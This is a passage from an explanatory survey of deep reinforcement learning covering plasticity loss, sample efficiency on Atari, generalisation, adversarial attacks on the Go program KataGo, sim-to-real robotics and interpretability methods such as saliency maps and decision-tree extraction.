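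Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, describe another way learning can slow down. If the agent keeps all its experience, a new episode makes up a tenth of the data after ten episodes but only a thousandth after 1,000. They prove that when each round of training starts from the previous solution, new data's contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of episodes. Changing targets add a second term that doesn't have to shrink, so the 1/*k* rule describes the whole gradient only when the target involves no bootstrapping. With a fixed-size memory, such as DQN's, the share of new data also stops shrinking once the memory is full. A shrinking share of new data would slow learning in a table too, but a table has no saddle points, which are flat places in the loss where a network can get stuck if its updates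 are small.

### Replacing weights

The simplest remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights and continue training. For Atari, researchers usually reset the last layers, where plasticity loss is concentrated, and keep the layers that process the image. For robots that observe joint angles instead of images, the networks are small and researchers often reset everything. The score drops after each reset and recovers as the network relearns from the replay memory. PPO has no replay memory, so a full reset may erase skills that the agent can't quickly regain.

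A gentler version, called shrink and perturb, mixes each old weight with a random one:

θ_new = αθ_old + (1 − α)ψ

With α = 0.8, an old weight of 2 and a random value ψ of −0.1 give a new weight of 1.58. If α is too high, the network recovers little plasticity, and if it is too low, the network loses what it has learned.

Plasticity injection, by Nikishin and colleagues, avoids the sudden drop. It freezes the network's last layers and adds two copies of them with the same new random weights. The output of one copy is added to the frozen layers' output, and the output of the other is subtracted. If the frozen layers output 5 and each copy outputs 0.3, the total is 5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5, so the injection doesn't change the predictions. Training then adjusts only the copy whose output is added. Researchers can also use the method as a test, since a large improvement after the injection means that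 plasticity loss was limiting the agent's performance.

Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation replaces individual neurons. After every update, it estimates each neuron's usefulness from the size of its output and its weights, then resets the least useful few in each layer, giving them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. The zeros prevent a new neuron from changing the network's output before it has learned anything, and a counter keeps the algorithm from resetting it again too soon. Keeping these records for every neuron takes considerable memory and computation.

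ReDo, by Sokar and colleagues, resets neurons in the same way but checks the dormancy scores only periodically. On 17 Atari games, using DQN at four times its usual replay ratio, ReDo scored higher than resets and weight decay. Performance collapsed when they reset random neurons or the most active ones instead, so the choice of neurons matters. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and resets are known to work better at even higher replay ratios.

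In newer networks, the size of a neuron's output can be a misleading sign of whether it can still learn. A leaky ReLU unit, for example, gives a small negative output where a ReLU unit would give 0, so it can look inactive and still learn. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore score each neuron by the size of its gradient, divided by the layer's average. Training already computes the gradients, so the score adds almost no computation. In a network with layer normalisation that learned to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and reset others with large ones. This comparison is partly circular because it uses gradient size as the true measure of a neuron's ability to learn. Agents using the new score also performed better than those using ReDo on such networks,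 and about as well on simpler ones, which is stronger evidence.

### Keeping the weights in shape

Other remedies are meant to prevent the damage. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to a ReLU unit centred near zero, so fewer units are permanently off. It also prevents the opposite problem, in which a unit's input is always positive and the unit acts as a linear one.

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, but by pulling everything towards zero it often interferes with value learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes pulling each weight towards its initial value instead, because random networks learn well:

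loss + λ Σ (w − w₀)²

A later variant sorts the current and initial weights before comparing them, so it preserves their distribution but lets individual weights change more. If two weights start at 0.1 and 0.5 and swap values, the original penalty is 0.32λ and the variant's is 0.

Two methods from 2026 address the unevenness across directions that effective rank measures. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix with the closest matrix whose singular values all equal 1. It first scales the matrix down and then repeatedly replaces each singular value *s* with 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³, so a value of 0.6 becomes 0.79, then 0.94, then 0.99. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this limits dormancy and keeps the rank high. In experiments on Atari games and simulated humanoid robots, they applied FIRE only once, halfway through training, and it outperformed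 ordinary resets. It adds less than 1% to training time.

In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that pushes the network's features to vary equally in all directions. The last layer has to follow moving targets, and their analysis shows that it corrects errors slowly in directions where the features vary little. With the penalty, networks recovered faster each time the labels changed in a photo classification test, and PQN agents had fewer dormant neurons and scored higher on Atari games.

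Wu and colleagues change how the program samples from its memory and do not modify the network. The chance of drawing a transition falls steadily with its age to a minimum. If the weighting spans a million steps, a transition 250,000 steps old is three-quarters as likely to be drawn as a new one.

| Remedy | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting layers | A drop in score and time to relearn | Risky without a replay memory |
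| Shrink and perturb | Little computation, but α needs tuning | Can restore too little or erase too much |
| Continual backpropagation | Records for every neuron at every update | Expensive in memory and computation |
| ReDo | Occasional checks and a threshold to tune | Misjudges neurons in newer networks; other methods beat it with PPO |
| Layer normalisation | Little computation | Harmful on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks |
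| Pulling weights towards initial values | A penalty strength to tune | Too strong a pull slows learning |

Combining remedies doesn't always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations. On average, agents trained with resets alone scored higher than those trained with resets and layer normalisation at every noise level. When the noise was added to the actions instead, the combination did better.

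### Why larger networks long failed to help

In supervised learning, larger networks usually perform better, but deep reinforcement learning agents used small ones for years. Enlarging these networks often helped little or made training fail. Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers at a high replay ratio. The score improved slightly at best, and about the same percentage of neurons went dormant, so much of the added capacity went unused. The normal-sized network with ReDo did far better than the wider networks without it, and the wider networks also improved with ReDo. In networks controlling simulated robots, adding depth made gradients grow uncontrollably unless researchers constrained the weights.

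BBF, an Atari agent from 2023, used a deeper network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that signals and gradients can bypass the block. Its training combined full resets of the last layers, shrink and perturb for the image-processing layers, and weight decay. This combination kept training stable at high replay ratios, and BBF got the best results on Atari 100k of any agent without a learned model.

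For simulated robots, BRO and SimBa enlarged the critic, the part of an actor-critic agent where plasticity loss is concentrated. Both stack residual blocks with layer normalisation. BRO also needs resets, weight decay and a different loss. SimBa instead normalises the observations using running statistics, and researchers can put its network into an existing agent such as SAC without changing the algorithm. SimBa is therefore better evidence that network design was a large part of the problem.

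Normalising only the outputs of layers still lets the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. A method called Normalize-and-Project therefore also rescales each weight matrix to a fixed length after updates. This prevents the unplanned fall in the learning rate, but that fall may have been useful. Lyle and colleagues found that the method may need a planned decrease instead, and that a simple linear schedule was enough.

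### Do researchers agree on a cause?

No single explanation has held up in tests. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), Lyle and colleagues examined the size of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of dead units, and found that none of them explained plasticity loss well. They put more emphasis on sharpness, which is how much the training loss can change when the weights change slightly. But in a later experiment by Lee and colleagues, resets helped more than an optimiser that greatly reduced sharpness, even though the resets left the network much sharper.

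*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) concludes that networks lose plasticity through several independent mechanisms, so blocking one may leave the others active. Many of these mechanisms start with a shift in the inputs to the units, which can leave a unit always on or always off. Having several independent causes would explain why successful agents tend to combine remedies, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because any remedy that fails may have missed one of the causes.

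Recent work on PPO hasn't settled why networks lose the ability to learn. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles that a program selected to suit the agents' current ability. On the most complex puzzles, the weights grew most and the rank of the features fell furthest. Limiting the size of the weights raised returns substantially, but the researchers don't claim that weight growth caused the decline. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that plasticity loss also depends strongly on how random the policy is. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss in their hardest noisy tasks.

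Klein and colleagues observe that general-purpose methods such as layer normalisation often outperform methods designed for plasticity, and also reduce overestimation and stabilise Baird's counterexample. They ask whether the deadly triad might really be a problem of poorly regularised networks. That may be partly true for deep agents, but the two-state example diverges even without a neural network.

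## How much experience do deep agents need, and do their skills carry over?

The standard amount of training for an Atari agent is 200 million frames per game, a convention Castro traces to DQN. At 60 frames per second, that is about 926 hours, or more than 38 days of continuous play. Researchers then usually train a new network from scratch for the next game.

### Why learning from a reward is slow

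A reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't show what would have been better. In a game with 18 joystick actions, the agent may have to try all of them in the same situation to find the best one, which a single labelled example would have shown. Chance makes this slower. If one move leads to a win in 55% of games and another in 50%, a standard formula gives about 1,560 games with each move for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent also has to work out which of its actions mattered, because a game with 1,000 actions may end with only one reward.

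Any learner faces these difficulties, even one that uses a table. A deep network must also learn its features from the same limited signal.

Learning is hardest when rewards are sparse, meaning that almost every action gives a reward of 0. The best-known example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder to a key, and most mistakes on the way lose the player a life. DQN's average score was 0. A simpler example is a corridor where the agent must pick the correct one of two actions at every step and goes back to the start after a mistake. An agent that acts at random gets through ten steps once in 1,024 attempts, but through 30 steps only about once in a billion. Until it reaches the end, every reward is 0, so it can't learn from the rewards which actions are better.

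One remedy is to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, such as

r + β/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and β sets the size of the bonus. After 100 visits the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. Counting works for a table, but the same screen rarely appears twice in a video game, so deep agents have to estimate novelty. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained one network to predict the output of another whose random weights never changed. The predictions were poor for unfamiliar screens, so the size of the error could serve as the bonus. Their agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge.

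In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to outperform the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames per game, or about 42 years of play. A successor needed 200 times fewer frames, still about twice as many as DQN used.

### Irpan's critique

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) collected failures that published papers tended to leave out. Rainbow, then the best version of DQN, needed 18 million frames (83 hours) before its median score across 57 Atari games reached human level, though most people learn an Atari game within minutes. The original DQN never reached that level. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even though they received their joint positions directly and didn't have to learn to process images.

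Other methods often did better. A planner that predicted the results of its actions with the physics simulator could control similar robots in nearly real time, with no training. Standard tree search, which used the Atari emulator in the same way, outscored DQN. Irpan acknowledged that these comparisons were unfair, since DQN had no such model, but pointed out that people who just want a working system may not care. At the time, Boston Dynamics, the best-known robotics company, relied on classical control methods.

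Poor exploration could also leave an agent stuck with a bad habit. In one run, the two-legged HalfCheetah ended up on its back and learned to move forward that way. Irpan guessed that it first learned that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a flip earned a little more, and by then it was easier to improve its movement upside down than to learn to run. Irpan limited the critique to deep reinforcement learning and wasn't confident that it applied to smaller problems with tables or linear features.

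About two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of these problems and could now train agents that generalised to unseen domains. The first claim has held up fairly well for data efficiency, at least on Atari.

### Human-level scores from two hours of play

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k, the benchmark whose noisy medians Agarwal and colleagues later examined. It allows an agent 100,000 actions per game, one five-hundredth of DQN's budget. That amounts to 111 minutes of play, and *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human tester practised for roughly as long.

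*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat human players in both mean and median score after only two hours of play. It learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible futures before acting. Schwarzer and colleagues then reached human level without a model. Their agent, BBF, makes eight updates per action, 32 times as many as DQN, and needs periodic network resets and weight decay to perform well with so much training.

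BBF also trains its network to predict its own features for future states, so it can learn even when the reward is 0. Removing this objective lowered its scores substantially. Two other settings change after each reset. The number of reward steps the agent adds up before bootstrapping gradually falls from ten, which makes learning fast but rough, to three. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% later. With two hours of play, BBF roughly matched the results DQN got from 500 times as much data.

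A world model is a network that learns to predict the next observation, the reward and whether the game has ended. The agent plays the real game for a while, trains the model on what happened, practises inside the model, and returns to the real game with a better policy. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent therefore needs real experience only to build the model. Every transition gives the model a labelled example, with or without a reward. However, the model's errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a sequence of 50 steps is entirely right only about 61% of the time.

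Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, trained a world model to predict which parts of the screen would change as well as the screen itself. Their best agent, EASimulus, had an interquartile mean of 1.004, where 1 is human level. They call this the first superhuman result for a world-model agent, but their comparison leaves out agents that search ahead, and Schwarzer and colleagues had already credited EfficientZero with an interquartile mean of at least 1. EfficientZero's successor, from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), also has a higher mean and median than EASimulus:

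| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 926 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| EASimulus | 2 hours | 1.82 | 0.77 |

Although these average scores are human-level, each agent beat the human score in only about half of the 26 games. EfficientZero did so in 14, and BBF and EASimulus in 12 each. In Breakout, EASimulus scored about eight times as high as a human on the normalised scale. In Private Eye, where the player searches a large map for clues, it scored 100 points and the human scored 69,571. The benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so it shows little about how well agents handle sparse rewards.

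Recent gains on this benchmark have been modest and have required a lot of computation. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) trained five BBF networks together and used the average of their estimates in every target. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging five estimates would reduce the typical error by 55%. With two updates per action, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but training took about eight times as much computation. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72, so the gain didn't come from size alone. The five networks also trained without a target network, which Schwarzer and colleagues had found essential for BBF.

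World models, too, use more computation so that the agent needs less play. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists training times for several of them on the same type of graphics processor, ranging from 7 to 168 hours for two hours of play. The extra computation is worthwhile when the experience comes from a robot that can break, but not when it comes from a fast simulator.

### Learning a game or learning its levels

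An agent that learns one game quickly may not have learned skills that carry over to others. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) used one shared model for all the Atari 100k games and reached a mean of 110% of human performance, while STORM, an existing agent, reached 114%. Sharing the model saved memory, but these averages give no sign that skill in one game helped with another.

For years, researchers tested agents on the same games the agents had trained on, so they couldn't easily see how narrow the skills were. This is like testing a supervised learning model on its training examples. The Atari console is also deterministic, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Random delays at the start and randomly repeated actions make this harder, but the levels stay the same. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF's design choices also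 helped on 29 games they hadn't used to develop it. This shows that the training method carries over to new games, though the agent still had to learn each one from scratch.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI separated training from testing in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on and then test it on new ones of the same kind.

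They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on a practically unlimited supply. With 100 levels, an agent plays each one thousands of times. The test scores rose with the number of training levels:

| Training levels | Result on new levels |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4,000 | Far below the training score |
| 16,000 | Closer, but still below the training score |
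| Practically unlimited | Best test score |

Deeper networks narrowed the gap, as did methods borrowed from supervised learning, such as weight penalties and random changes to the images. A year later the team released Procgen, which includes CoinRun, and in some of its games agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Researchers later found a different failure that arose because the coin was always at the right-hand end, in which agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

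Deep networks did not introduce this problem, since a table can't generalise at all. Hand-built features such as "distance to the next obstacle" would carry over much better to new CoinRun levels, but only because a designer had decided what the levels have in common. A network has to learn this from its training levels, and if there are only a few, it can use accidental details, such as the background, to identify the level and repeat memorised actions.

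*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, gives the problem a common definition. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training in the test environments. The survey treats a task as a family of Markov decision processes, one for each context *c*, which might be a level's seed, the strength of gravity or the colour of the walls. The generalisation gap is the difference between two average returns:

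gap = E[return | training contexts] − E[return | test contexts]

If the test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, as in CoinRun, more training contexts will usually shrink the gap. Generalising beyond that distribution is much harder. An agent trained with gravity between 8 and 12 may fail at 15, and nothing in its data determines how it should behave there, so any method that works must rely on an assumption about how the contexts are related. Kirk and colleagues therefore criticise benchmarks that only generate levels at random. Researchers can't control what differs between two levels, so they can't tell which kind of change caused a failure.

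Newer agents cope better with some changes. Peng and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies in an unchanging scene, then tested them with random colours or with videos playing in the background. Agents performed 45% better when their world model predicted changes on the screen. These tests changed the task's appearance but not its physics or goal. Other benchmarks use entirely new games and count how many actions an agent needs to learn them. The score described in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need* (2026) squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's, so an agent that takes five times as many actions as a human to clear a level gets only 4% of the credit.

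### Beating a superhuman Go program

A high average score can also hide a serious weakness within a single game. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an opponent with reinforcement learning solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

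The program that beat KataGo didn't play Go well, and amateurs could beat an early version of it. Its most effective tactic was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe and didn't defend it until too late. The tactic also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

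Self-play trains a program to do well against opponents similar to itself, but the worst case depends on the opponent that suits it least:

average case: E[win rate against opponent *o*]

worst case: min over *o* of the win rate against *o*

Suppose a program misjudges one position in a million. It might never meet such a position against ordinary opponents, so more games against them would only increase our confidence in it. But an opponent that can steer the game towards that position will win every time. KataGo's record against humans and other programs was therefore good evidence of its average skill, but little evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained to find its mistakes.

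Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Each offered some protection against known attacks, but they then trained new opponents against the defended programs:

| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

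Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The third result was that the transformer had the same weakness, even though it can relate distant stones directly. This suggests that convolutional networks' way of building up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods is not the only cause of misjudging a large ring. Go should be a favourable case for defence, since its rules are exact and a program can practise against as many opponents as its developers have the computing power to run.

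### From simulation to real robots

Robots usually train in simulation and may do worse when they leave it. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the simulation-to-reality gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where ψ is the same measure of performance in both settings. If a robot completes a task 95% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time in reality, the gap is 25 percentage points. The differences can come from any part of the Markov decision process. Real cameras are noisy and miss things, motors respond late, objects slide differently than the simulator predicts, and a reward designed in simulation may overlook situations that occur outside it.

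The most common remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator during training. For each episode, the program might pick a robot weight between 8 and 12 kg, change the friction of the floor and delay the motors by a random amount. Training maximises the policy's average return over all these versions, and researchers hope that reality will resemble one of them. The idea is the same as adding levels to CoinRun, except that the policy is tested in the real world. Da and colleagues caution that too much variation can make training diverge. Some researchers therefore start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves, as OpenAI did for a robotic hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

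Domain randomisation maximises average performance, so it can still produce a policy that does badly in a rare combination of conditions. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists methods that train for performance under any shift in the physics within a set bound, but these offer no protection if the real physics falls outside that bound.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) graded the maturity of published solutions from 0 to 5, regardless of how difficult the task was. Level 0 means tests only in simulation. Levels 1 and 2 cover limited and diverse laboratory conditions, levels 3 and 4 cover confined and diverse real-world conditions, and level 5 means use in a commercial product. The grades depend on what researchers chose to report, and many papers described only a single real-world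 trial.

In a 2025 summary of the survey, Tang and colleagues explain why some skills have advanced further than others:

| Skill | Progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and navigation | Many solutions at levels 3–4 | Movement on the ground is fairly easy to simulate |
| Grasping and assembly | Training in simulation often works | Designers can reward each bit of progress |
| Picking and placing varied objects | Less success with simulation | Tasks differ too much |
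| Working with people | Few real-world successes | Accurate simulation and real practice are both impractical |
| Several robots together | Few real-world successes | Stable, scalable algorithms are missing |

Four-legged walking is the clearest success. Firms including Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Swiss-Mile now use reinforcement learning to control their robots, although Irpan had cited Boston Dynamics as a company that did without it. Applications include industrial inspection, deliveries and rescue work. Reinforcement learning for urban driving, by contrast, was still limited to simulation and strictly confined tests.

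The walking robots depend on more than randomisation. Tang and colleagues describe how researchers measured real motors and trained a network to imitate them inside the simulator. Many teams also train two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives exact information about the terrain, which only a simulator can provide. The student learns to imitate the teacher's actions from the sensor readings that a real robot would have, usually including a history of recent ones. The history helps because a robot can't measure directly how slippery the ground is, but can infer it from how its feet have just moved. Jumping and recovery from falls are less mature skills, and researchers had tested them only on flat surfaces.

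Manipulation has progressed differently, through training on the real robot. In a system published in 2025, Jianlan Luo and colleagues combined off-policy learning with human demonstrations and let a person take over when the robot was about to fail. Robot arms learned tasks such as inserting computer parts and fitting a timing belt in one to two and a half hours of real-world practice each, with success rates near 100%. The demonstrations and corrections supplied much of the information that a sparse reward lacks, so the robot had far less to discover by chance. But each task required its own policy, demonstrations and practice.

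## Can anyone tell why a deep agent acts as it does?

A person can read a small table or a short linear rule directly, but a deep network has millions of unnamed weights, and nobody can work out from them why the agent took a particular action.

A very simple rule can sometimes do the same job as a deep network. In cart-pole, a standard control task, a cart has to move to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network that got the maximum reward of 200, then matched its score with a rule that checks one yes-or-no condition on the state and pushes the cart left or right accordingly. Nobody could have told from the network's weights that such a simple rule would be enough.

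Other policies really are complicated, and writing them in a readable form doesn't make them easy to understand. If a policy is written as a table with a billion rows, a person can look up any entry and still not understand what the agent is doing overall.

### Why an action is harder to explain than a label

Anyone can check an image classifier's label of "dog" by looking at the photograph. An agent's action is much harder to check, since moving left may be right only because of a reward that arrives 40 steps later. The agent's value estimate doesn't reveal that reason, as a Q-value of 5.5 could mean one large reward soon or several small ones later. Q-values stored in a table have the same ambiguity, so this part of the difficulty is older than deep networks.

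The cause of an action may also be missing from the current screen, because many agents carry information forward from earlier frames. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues' study of an agent that plays CoinRun, used a network without memory so that the researchers would not have to visualise several frames at once.

A third complication is that the agent's own behaviour determined what it trained on. Its network still outputs an action in situations the agent never reached, but nothing in training made that action sensible. If two things always occurred together in training, observers can't tell which one the agent responds to. In CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level, so seeing it predicts success whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the far end.

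Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort explanation methods into four groups:

| Level | What the method looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Parts of the observation that affected the action | Heat maps of the screen |
| State | Moments that decided how an episode ended | Replacing some actions with random ones |
| Dataset | Experiences that shaped the policy | Estimating the effect of removing one transition |
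| Model | A policy that people can read | Decision trees |

Dataset-level methods face an extra obstacle in reinforcement learning because removing one early experience might slightly change the policy, which would then have collected different data from that point on. The survey mostly leaves the study of a trained network's inner workings to future research, although this kind of work has produced some of the most informative results so far.

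### Heat maps of the screen

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that had the most effect on a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the current frame, running the network again and measuring how much its scores for the actions changed:

S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

Here z is the score for an action with the original frame, z′ is its score with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all actions. Repeating this for patches across the screen gives the map. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain, so the scores change a lot if the agent needs to know exactly where the ball is.

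Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents they had deliberately made flawed. They trained these agents to imitate an expert agent and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that showed the expert's next move. Control agents saw meaningless pixels in the same place. All the agents played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

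They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the one that the researchers had deliberately made to rely on hints. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the other. The maps helped, but 13 students were still wrong or undecided.

Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. One of the Pong agents beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As it lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a completely predictable opponent and was carrying out a precise series of moves. They may be right, but they blurred only the newest frame, and this agent had a memory, so it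 could still have been using the ball's earlier positions. Playing it against a different opponent would have been a more direct test.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely ran such tests. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

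They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind the bricks. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting changed, and it still didn't match the original when they moved the ball and paddle as well. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels.

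The other game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent might use the score to track its position along its route. Replacing the display with random numbers made the agent play worse but barely changed the maps. The maps had correctly shown that the agent depended on the display, but not how. They also seemed to highlight enemies more when they came close to the player, but measurements showed no substantial correlation with distance, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

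These experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can fail a simple test. They covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often such readings are wrong in general. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which is also how the maps worked best for Greydanus and colleagues. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that some poorly performing agents weren't tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward and found that the agents got 0 for being caught, so they had no direct penalty to learn from.

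Part of the trouble is that a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 11. Blurring one patch changes them to 4 and 5, which gives a saliency of 36, though the agent still picks the second action. Blurring another patch changes them to 10.6 and 10.4, which gives a saliency of only 0.36, but now the agent picks the first action. A map made this way would highlight the first patch, even though only the second changed the agent's choice.

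Huber and colleagues compared five saliency methods on four Atari games. Among other things, they checked whether each method's maps depended on what the network had learned. If scrambling the network's weights barely changes a map, the map can't be explaining the trained policy.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to read, such as a decision tree. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through the tests ends in an action. Learning a good tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult, so VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

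The network plays some games, and the tree learns to predict the network's actions. Then the tree plays. Its mistakes take it into states that the network would have avoided, so the program records what the network would do in those states, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. The program repeats this many times (80 in one experiment) and keeps the best tree.

VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would be expensive. It samples each state in proportion to

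V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the value of the network's policy and the value of the worst available action. If these are 10 and 9.9, any action will do and the weight is 0.1. If they are 10 and 0, the weight is 10, and the state appears in the training data 100 times as often. This made the trees much smaller. A perfect score in Atari Pong took 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older imitation method that treated all mistakes alike.

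The Pong tree, however, used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which a separate step extracted from the screen. This reintroduced the hand-chosen features that deep networks had made unnecessary. A tree that tested individual pixels would be hard for anyone to follow.

A tree can also match the network's score without matching its behaviour. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes scored perfectly, as the network had. Bastani and colleagues then searched for starting positions from which the tree could lose, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't have this flaw. Anything they proved about the tree was therefore true only of the tree, so anyone who wanted the guarantee would have to use the tree instead of the network. But the researchers could repair the tree by adding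 one question at the top, which is not possible with a network.

Harder tasks need trees that are barely readable. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. A person can trace how such a tree chose one action, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this isn't enough to make the tree interpretable, because nobody could work through the whole calculation themselves. Such trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

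### What a proof can cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can prove things about them. Formal verification, as this is known, can cover infinitely many situations at once, where a test covers only one. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe the basic form of such a proof for a network *f*:

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y

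X is a set of possible inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, X might contain every reading that a slightly faulty sensor could give in a certain situation, and Y might contain only the action "brake". For agents, researchers usually want to prove that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does.

Exact methods turn the network into a large set of equations and inequalities. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0, so the solver may have to consider two cases per unit. Ten units can give 1,024 combinations, and 30 can give over a billion. Good solvers rule out many combinations early, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

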